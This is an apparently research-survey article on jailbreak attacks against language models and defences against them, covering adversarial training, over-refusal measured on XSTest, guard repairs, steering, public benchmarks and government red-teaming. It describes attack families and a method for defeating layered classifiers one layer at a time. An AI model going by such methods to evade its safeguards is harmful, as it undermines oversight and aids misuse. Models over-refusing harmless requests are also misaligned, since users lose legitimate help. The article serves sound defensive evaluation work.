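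Another test used a single-message attack, which differed more from the conversations used in training. AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that develops its own attack strategies, succeeded within three attempts on 68% of requests to the original model and 12% of those to the trained one. Within ten attempts, it succeeded on 91% and 38%. The training gave considerable protection against this attack, but the protection weakened as the attacker made more attempts.

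### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

A fixed set of held-out attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues' 2025 reasoning study included two earlier defences that train a model's internal representations, not just its refusals. Representation rerouting disrupts the internal states that lead to harmful answers, and latent adversarial training exposes the model to harmful disturbances of its activations. None of the five attacks in that comparison succeeded more than 4% of the time against either defence.

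Several of the same researchers then worked on *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o to extract attack strategies from ten research papers and gave these strategies to a reasoning model. The model attacked the defended systems, analysed its failed attempts and trained on its successful ones. It then broke representation rerouting on 73% of test goals and latent adversarial training on 57%.

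These rates are for eight attempts per goal. If the attempts were independent, a 15% success rate per attempt would be enough to reach 73%. Even so, the result is far worse than the fixed tests would have suggested, and the attacker had not been trained against the second defence.

The researchers next trained the first defender to refuse the attacks that had succeeded against it. Before this training, fiction and role-play made up about a quarter of the successful attacks, more than any other category. Afterwards they made up less than 5%, and the largest categories were neutral technical language and indirect or hypothetical questions, at just under a quarter each.

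If role-play stops working, the other categories can make up a larger share of successful attacks even if each of them also becomes less effective. The attacker's apparent move to other methods may therefore only reflect how shares are calculated. The attacker's overall success rate eventually fell to 7%, so the repairs blocked more attacks than they enabled. The published shares do not show whether the success rate of any single category rose.

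### The cost in refused harmless requests

Training against attacks can also make a safeguard activate on harmless features. The CHASE defender refused none of 100 ordinary prompts from Alpaca. On XSTest, it refused 99% of the harmful prompts but answered only 44.4% of the 250 safe ones.

The defender's mistakes were concentrated in questions about fictional characters' private details, of which it answered only 16%, and questions set in a safe context such as a game, of which it answered only 8%. It answered 96% of questions about public figures' private details and 76% of requests for definitions. The defender seems to have learned to treat fiction as suspicious, a predictable result of training on attacks that use fiction.

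Markasserithodi and colleagues describe this as both the drawback and the strength of their method, because many real jailbreaks rely on invented scenarios. That argument would be stronger if protection required so much over-refusal. The table below shows how other versions of the same model performed on XSTest. The studies used different judges, so small differences mean little.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
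|---|---|
| Original | 92–93% |
| TRACE | 93.6% |
| AttentionSwitch, trained on plain requests | 89.2% |
| STAIR, an earlier reasoning defence | 62.0% |
| CHASE | 44.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 30 examples | 1.2% |

The harmless training examples help explain the difference between CHASE and TRACE. CHASE used general Alpaca prompts, so its perfect score on other Alpaca prompts was for the same kind of request it was trained on. TRACE's training data included 600 harmless conversations on sensitive topics. Xue and colleagues' experiments with matched examples also suggest that training should include harmless examples similar to the harmful ones. *AttentionSwitch* had no such examples, but it may have avoided heavy over-refusal because it adjusts only about 10,000 numbers in a model with billions.

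The last row of the table shows why a high rejection rate is not enough. After ordinary fine-tuning on 30 examples, five models rejected an average of 96.1% of attacks, almost the same as with AttentionSwitch. But they had mostly learned to refuse, and on average answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless prompts.

CHASE also made its defender less capable. The defender's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation and reasoning marked out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in subjects such as mathematics and science. Miah and colleagues found little change in their model's general abilities, but TRACE takes more computation because it writes about 250 tokens of reasoning before each reply in an ordinary conversation and about 520 during an attack.

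Adding a test set to the training data can hide over-refusal. Wang and colleagues included XSTest in the training data for their lifelong defender to prevent over-refusal, so a good XSTest score for that model would be weak evidence of how it treats other harmless requests.

### Repairing a guard after an attack

No training set will include every future attack, so developers also need to repair safeguards after they fail. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how much a developer could learn from one example of a successful attack. They used six attack strategies, including PAIR, encoding, gradual escalation and prompts filled with examples of harmful answers.

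The researchers applied the repair to a guard model that screened inputs to GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B. For each strategy, they asked another language model 1,000 times to imitate one successful prompt with different harmful goals. They then fine-tuned the guard on these imitations and on harmless conversations.

The repair cut the average success rate of the same strategies more than 240-fold, and that of variants the guard had not seen more than 15-fold. Much of the reduction came from the imitations. The average success rate across both tests was 12% when the researchers repeated the original examples instead of generating new ones, and about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations.

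Some repair methods protected against a wider range of attacks than others. A set of text-matching rules also reduced the success of the original strategies more than 15-fold after one example of each, but it was noticeably worse against the variants. Such rules block particular patterns of characters, so an attacker can often avoid them by changing how the prompt is written.

Even the 15-fold reduction shows transfer only within families of attacks, because the guard trained on all six families at once. In the encoding family, for example, it trained on two codes and was tested on Morse code. The test variant of the gradual escalation attack added encoding, which the guard had seen elsewhere in its training. Measuring transfer between families would have required leaving a whole family out of training.

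The repaired guard blocked only slightly more harmless conversations than before. Peng and colleagues note that this result may be optimistic, because these conversations came from the same collection as the harmless training data. They also assume that a developer can identify successful attacks after they happen. The approach suits attacks that each cause limited damage, but a repair comes too late if the first harmful answer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

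Repairing a separate guard has the advantage over retraining the chat model of leaving the chat model's own refusals unchanged, so it can't make that model answer more requests in Zulu, for instance. The guard may still lose some of its ability to detect other attacks, and fine-tuning on six strategies does not test for this.

### Repairs inside the model

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) studies what happens around a single failure when a developer changes the model's activations. It uses 400 harmful prompts, 50 for each of eight open models, and each prompt had already produced a usable harmful answer from its model.

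They then generated 29 neighbours for each prompt. Nineteen kept the harmful intent but changed the wording, punctuation, spelling or language. Five were harmless requests with the same structure, and five were harmless requests that reused the alarming words. A precise repair should make the model refuse the first group and answer the other two.

The researchers tested four steering methods, which change a model's activations as it runs but not its weights. AST steers the model towards refusal on every prompt, while CAST does so only when the activations match a chosen pattern. AdaSteer adjusts the steering according to signs of harm, and AlphaSteer learns steering designed to have little effect on harmless prompts. The table gives results for two of the four models tested. The harmful column includes the original prompt.

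| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful refused | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless answered | Gemma 3 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 3 4B: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 31.2% | 97.1% | 18.2% | 98.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 94.8% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 87.1% | 28.4% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 58.5% | 76.8% |

All four methods extended refusal well beyond the original wording, but they also blocked similar harmless requests. Methods that give similar protection can differ in how many harmless requests they block. AST and AdaSteer made Gemma refuse almost the same share of harmful prompts, but Gemma answered about three times as many harmless ones with AdaSteer.

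A test of general knowledge would have missed some of this damage. CAST lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.07 percentage points, but the share of prompts Llama answered fell by 26 points among harmless prompts similar to the repaired failures. Few MMLU questions resemble those prompts, so a model can refuse them and still keep its score.

With AlphaSteer, Llama mostly refused harmless requests that had the same structure as the harmful prompt. A developer who checked only for sensitive words would have missed these refusals. Testing harmless requests with sensitive words separately from those with the same structure is more useful than a single over-refusal score because it indicates which feature the repair has turned into a trigger.

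These methods all increase a general tendency to refuse, so the results may not apply to a repair that changes something specific to one attack. Canesse and colleagues also leave open how repairs would interact if there were many of them. Each repair might block a small set of harmless requests, and these sets could add up or overlap. Their tests on neighbours of a failure show how far a repair spreads around it, but not whether the repair makes a distant bypass easier.

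### When one repair affects other routes

The evidence suggests that a repair can help against other attacks in two ways. It may teach the model to recognise something that those attacks also contain, as CHASE seems to have done with fictional framing, or it may improve how the model uses signs of harm that it already detects. The reasoning training and AttentionSwitch fit the second explanation, because both protected models against disguises that were missing from their training data. This second kind of repair should work against a wider range of attacks, but only those where the model can recognise the harm under the disguise.

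A repair that depends on the surface features of one attack will probably leave the model vulnerable to others. Training on PAIR reduced PAIR's harmfulness score by 79% but PAP's by only 4%. Training on generated imitations of an attack can extend the repair to new wordings of that attack, but none of these experiments shows that imitations alone extend it to an unrelated family of attacks.

When training against some attacks weakens a model's defences against others, the cause seems to be changing the model's weights without rehearsing behaviour it had already learned. This could explain why both versions of the CHASE training weakened refusal of translated JailbreakBench requests. The theorem about multiple perturbations does not imply that this loss is unavoidable. Adding translated requests to the training data might prevent it, though Markasserithodi and colleagues did not test this.

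After each repair, a developer needs to retest every known attack family, including those the model used to resist. The developer should also rerun the attack methods against the repaired model, because testing the CHASE defender with saved prompts missed most of the attacks that PAIR could still carry out. Tests with harmless requests should include some that share the subject, wording or structure of the training attacks, because the model is most likely to start wrongly refusing those.

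## Tests of whole systems across many attack families

A company that sells access to a chat model usually adds other safeguards to it. One guard model may screen the user's message, another may check the reply while the model writes it, and the company may ban accounts that keep asking for forbidden help. An attacker has to get past all of these, so repairing one makes little difference if another was already stopping the attack. Several organisations therefore test whole systems, or models as their developers release them, with attacks from many families.

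How designers sample attacks affects what a whole-system test can show. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, sorts known attacks by how they work and takes examples from each category. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, breaks attacks into parts and recombines them. Red-teamers, people a developer asks to break its system, choose each new attack based on how the last one failed.

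### Sorting attacks by how they work

A long list of attacks may cover few mechanisms if many of them use the same trick. The taxonomy behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which came out in October 2026, divides attacks that fit in a single text message into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. It assigns each attack only to its main mechanism, so anyone can identify which mechanisms a test leaves out. The type of harm is classified separately, so a request for help with fraud counts as a non-violent crime whether it is written in a cipher or placed inside a story.

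The benchmark has 12 attacks, with at least one from each of the eight categories. Since each attack counts towards only one mechanism, at least five of the 17 mechanisms have no attack. The researchers dropped one attack from the results because of a problem with their automatic judge. That removed the deceptive-framing category, leaving 11 attacks in seven categories. MLCommons (2026) plans to add attacks for every branch of the taxonomy.

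Most attacks have settings that affect how well they work. The researchers tried different settings on about 15 practice requests and kept the ones that worked best against three models. This avoids testing a weak version of an attack, but settings that suit one model may not suit another. One of the three models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also in the final test, so its result may look slightly worse than it should.

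### The same requests with and without an attack

The benchmark uses 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. To choose them, the researchers sent about 12,000 requests to 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two. They then favoured requests that most systems had handled safely, and two reviewers made the final choice. Systems could plausibly answer the selected requests but usually would not, so an attack has room to raise the unsafe rate. Because of this selection, the unsafe rates don't describe ordinary harmful requests.

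Eight open-weight systems received each request both plainly and in disguise. The difference is the Resilience Gap:

$$RG = NVR_{\text{baseline}} - NVR_{\text{attack}}$$

Here $NVR$ is the non-violating rate, the share of replies that the judge considers safe. Across all the systems, hazards and attacks, unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. The table shows five of the hazards:

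| Hazard | Unsafe replies without attack | Unsafe replies under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | 15.1 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.2% | 14.8% | 9.6 |
| Intellectual property | 14.1% | 22.7% | 8.6 |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% | 4.1 |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | −2.6 |
| All 11 hazards | 11.1% | 18.7% | 7.6 |

Without an attack, the systems were about 13 times as likely to give an unsafe reply about sexual content as about violent crime, but under attack the two rates were almost the same. The safeguards that looked strongest on plain requests weakened the most, which suggests that they relied largely on recognising the request in its usual form. However, the rate for violent crime without an attack is based on only three unsafe replies out of 192.

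A system can have a small Resilience Gap and still be unsafe. The gap for sexual content is negative mainly because the systems already gave many unsafe replies before the attacks. Readers need both the Resilience Gap, which measures how much harm an attack adds, and the unsafe rate under attack, which measures how much harm gets through.

Role-play and templates were the most effective category, producing unsafe replies 35.7% of the time. Attacks that ask for the answer inside a structured format, such as a data file, came next at 32.8%. Encoding, direct orders to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text all fell between 12.0% and 14.9%. The rate for encoding may be low partly because weaker systems fail to decode the request, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in 2023.

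The overall figure of 18.7% is an average over the attacks. Someone who tried all of them on each request would succeed at least 35.7% of the time, and possibly far more often. MLCommons has not published the results for individual requests, or each system's results by attack category, so outsiders cannot build a transfer table. It also withholds the exact attacks so that developers cannot train on them.

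Another source of doubt is the judge, a group of language models that rates whether a reply treats the harm as acceptable and whether it gives usable help. When the researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 859 replies, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates cannot apply to the benchmark, because the judge would then report at least 37.9% unsafe replies even for a system that never gave any. It must have made far fewer false alarms in the main test, perhaps because more of the replies were plain refusals. Its false alarm rate there is unknown, so the figures are better for comparing systems than for estimating how often an attack works.

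### Systems that did better under attack

Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative Resilience Gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies to disguised requests than to plain ones. GPT-OSS 120B's gap was only 3.3 points. The three smaller systems averaged about 21 points, so the five larger ones averaged close to zero if each system counts equally.

The average gap was much larger in the first version of the benchmark, at 19.8 points for text, and according to MLCommons, all 39 models scored below their ordinary safety ratings when attacked. However, the two versions used different systems, requests, attacks and judges. The drop may come mainly from including large systems, since the smaller systems' results are close to the earlier average.

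A negative gap may arise because the system refused prompts written in the style of the attack regardless of their content, as Claude v1.3 seems to have done with role-play. Such a model would do better on a disguised harmful request than on a plain borderline one, but it would also refuse a novelist who happened to use a familiar role-play template.

A model may sometimes reasonably refuse a request because of its style, even if it would have answered the same request in plain language. Few people encode an innocent question about chemistry, so the encoding is some evidence about the user's intentions.

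The system may also have misinterpreted the disguised request, or the judge may have misclassified a harmful answer in an unusual format as safe. Chance could explain a gap of a few points, since each system's baseline comes from only 264 replies. At an unsafe rate of 11%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way.

Harmless requests in the same disguises would help distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark has none. A model that refuses because of the style would refuse the harmless requests too, one that misunderstands the format would give irrelevant answers to both kinds, and one that recognises the harm would answer the harmless requests and refuse the harmful ones. Scale AI's *Fortress*, which covers national security and public safety, reports over-refusal scores alongside its model rankings. It pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one, though such a pair isolates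 the effect of style only if both prompts have the same disguise.

### Attacks built from parts

Real attackers often combine methods, for example by putting an encoded request inside a story. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested combinations systematically for FAR.AI. They collected 67 building blocks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums:

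- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example in a story or an unfinished document
- 21 augmentations, which support it, for example by appealing to a false authority
- 17 transformations, which change its form, for example by encoding it or turning it into a picture
- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first reply

An attack has one core strategy, any number of compatible augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. This gives over 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the core strategies, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 from the same components.

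They tested these attacks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 harmful requests for each of the five domains. An attack first had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 others. The survivors faced all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of these counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one domain:

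| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

About 77% of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert mostly left out blocks that help little. Random and expert attacks tended to succeed against the same models in the same domains. Timm and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise improved attacks on known weak points and did not uncover new kinds of weak points. But the expert had to use the same 67 blocks, so the experiment gave the expert little chance to find new kinds.

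The two models without universal jailbreaks first ran at a medium level of reasoning, while Grok and Gemini ran at a high level. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to break, so this difference did not favour the two stronger models. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test.

After 1,000 random attacks without a success, up to about 0.3% of the combinations could still be universal, by the rule of three. That would be hundreds of thousands of working attacks.

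### How strict the 75% threshold is

An automatic judge decided whether each attack had succeeded. Compared with human labels, it wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed successes equally often for every attack, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so such an attack would score about 67% and usually fall short of universal.

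The misses may have been concentrated among borderline replies, in which case they would have reduced the measured success of the strongest attacks less. Even so, the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The test found no universal jailbreaks for biology in either model, but this is only weak evidence that their biology safeguards are strong.

Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology against the older Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. The same judge scored both models, so biological answers probably became harder to get. But an attack that works on half of the biological requests would not count as universal, so Grok 4.5's safeguard may still be far from complete.

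In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The expert used the same attacks in every domain. If the newer model had learned to resist a particular disguise, that disguise should also have worked less well in chemistry. The improvement therefore seems to depend on the subject of the request rather than its form, which fits the earlier evidence that models recognise different dangers in different ways.

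### The price of a universal jailbreak

The costs in the table are simple averages, the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, gives an even lower figure of $24 for cyber requests to Grok 4.5. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and a hundred versions of the same trick are not a hundred separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a careful attacker would spend to find and confirm one:

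$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per candidate} \times \text{candidates tried} \times \text{redundancy}$$

The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and runs the promising ones on about 100. The redundancy term corrects for near-duplicates. The overlap between two attacks is the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out any block that all the candidates have. For $n$ equally reliable attacks with an average overlap of $\rho$, the researchers' formula simplifies to

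$$\text{redundancy} = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

Suppose ten attacks work. If they share no blocks, redundancy is 1, and finding one takes a tenth of the effort it would take if only one worked. If they are all the same, redundancy is 10, and the effort does not fall. With an overlap of 0.5, redundancy is 5.5, and the effort falls only to 55% of what it would be with one working attack.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
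|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The corrected costs are higher than the simple averages but still small. Changing the assumptions changed the amounts but not the ranking of the models.

The parts two attacks share don't reliably show whether they exploit the same weakness. Attacks with no parts in common may both work by lowering the same refusal signal, as Yu and colleagues found for four methods, and a single repair might then stop both. Two attacks that share most of their parts may still exploit different weaknesses if each depends on the part that differs. A developer could check by repairing the system against one attack and seeing which others still work, but outside testers cannot do this with a closed model.

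The $14,000 figure for the strongest models is the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search with FAR.AI's tools, if such jailbreaks are as common as they could be given that testing found none. It doesn't apply to an attacker who searches in another way.

FAR.AI uses the results to define a Minimal Standard, under which no known or easily found version of these attacks should reliably get usable help with the five threats. Other developers have already learned to prevent the weaknesses that make a model fail, though a model that passes may still have weaknesses outside the list. Gleave acknowledges in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for many of the leading developers, so it has working relationships with companies it ranks.

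Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to their target, which they say cost too much to run at this scale. They note that these attacks can be especially effective against the strongest systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

### Results for newer models

The four models in FAR.AI's table are no longer the newest. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company that also tests models privately for AI developers, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. Most measure something other than resistance to jailbreaks, but one covers prompt injection. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, and 94.3% against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

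If the attempts were independent, these figures would correspond to about 0.16% per attempt for Argon and 17% for Nemotron. Gray Swan developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, but the poor result for Nvidia's model gives no sign of favouritism. The good results for Gemini 4 don't show that Google has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro, because a model can learn to ignore instructions in a web page and still answer a harmful request from its user. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

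### Experts against layered safeguards

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that screen the user's messages and Claude's replies. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples that follow a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe a contest to break an early version. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded.

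The early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and cut the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then let the public attack it for a week in February 2025. Four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, so the low success rate on 10,000 fixed attacks did not mean that a determined attacker couldn't find one. The earlier contest used different questions and classifiers, so the results of the two contests do not contradict each other.

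Attackers had found ways to make a harmful reply look harmless to a classifier given only that reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor system that judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it, and also uses probes on the model's internal activations. Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours on the new system without finding a universal jailbreak, and it refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

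Government testers have had more success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests unreleased models in cooperation with their developers. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team, which works with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, had broken every frontier system it tested, although the attacks had become much harder to develop. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to build a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

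For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's activations while it writes. If the activations suggest harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while another model checks it. A separate monitor scans conversations, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the monitoring system caught 94.8% of cases in a difficult biology test and 80.6% in a cyber test.

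OpenAI is most concerned about universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If the monitor had an independent 19.4% chance of missing each harmful step, it would miss all of five steps only about 0.03% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because a method that hides one step from the monitor will probably hide the next.

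OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for such attacks. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, under the best attack and 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the disguise barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after repairs, though OpenAI reports the zero for this attack only.

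AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, often within hours. Some of them worked on long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

### How adaptive attackers get further

The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave very different results depending on who was attacking:

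| Test | Does the attacker adapt? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, 1,000 random attacks | No | No universal jailbreak |
| FAR.AI, 500 expert-built attacks | No | No universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI's automated search | Yes | Best attack fell from 10.0% to 0% after repairs |
| AISI's experts | Yes | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |

Some of the difference may come from timing. FAR.AI ran its tests in the week after the system card came out, and by then OpenAI had worked on the weaknesses AISI reported. FAR.AI also used questions in an ordinary chat, while some of AISI's jailbreaks worked on long tasks with tools.

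AISI also had unusual access. It knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, could read the monitor's reasoning and saw at once which classifier had flagged a message. Seeing which classifier responded helps most against a system with several layers. Suppose a system has two safeguards, and one in 1,000 random variations of an attack gets past each, independently of the other. Only one variation in a million gets past both, so an attacker who tries them blindly needs about a million attempts. An attacker who can see which safeguard blocked each attempt may be able to find a part that defeats one safeguard, keep it, and vary the rest until the attack gets past the other. If the parts do not interfere with each other, this takes about 2,000 attempts.

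Ordinary attackers see much less than AISI did and may lose their accounts after repeated attempts, so the few hours AISI took don't show how long a criminal would need. But a system faces many attackers over its lifetime, and they can share what they learn. OpenAI's decision to give testers this access makes sense because they find weaknesses sooner with it than without it.

Earlier experiments had similar results. The CHASE defender resisted saved PAIR prompts but not PAIR when it was run live. In Conley and Chang's tests, attack success rates for single prompts and adaptive conversations differed by more than 15 percentage points on eight of 15 models, though the adaptive conversations did not always succeed more often.

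Fixed attacks still have advantages. They test every system in the same way and are easy enough to repeat after each update, so they can show when a repair has weakened another defence. Any attack that succeeds also proves that the safeguards can be bypassed. If none succeeds, the result applies only to the attacks in the sample and others drawn in the same way. An adaptive test is closer to what a capable attacker would do, but its result depends on the testers' skill, time and access, so two such tests are hard to compare. If experts find no successful attack, that is stronger evidence than a clean result from fixed attacks, but someone else may still find one, as may have happened with the first Constitutional Classifiers.

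### Rating how much one jailbreak opens up

Once a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how urgent it is. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft system for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari in *Explained*. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then.

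Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft framework that gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Capability gain compares the help the jailbreak provides with what attackers can already get elsewhere, and capability scope measures how broad that help is. The other two scores measure how easy the jailbreak is to use and to find. The four scores produce a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other scores can move it.

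A jailbreak scores 0 for scope if it works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it to others. It scores 3 if, without redesign, it works in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack, such as finding software flaws and writing malware. FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak instead requires success on 75% of the requests in a single domain. A jailbreak that reliably helped with every kind of malware and nothing else would meet a threshold like FAR.AI's for malware requests but would not earn the top score for scope.

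Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July 2026. Its draft also scores breadth, on the grounds that a technique that works on many tasks is more likely to cover every step of an attack. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.

Both drafts measure how many harmful requests one bypass opens up. A separate number, how many different bypasses open up the same request, determines how much a developer gains by closing one of them. A system with a hundred narrow jailbreaks could receive a low score for each, even though an attacker who knew them all could use a different one for each step. Anthropic's draft partly accounts for this by letting assessors raise a jailbreak's rating when it becomes more dangerous in combination with others that are still open.
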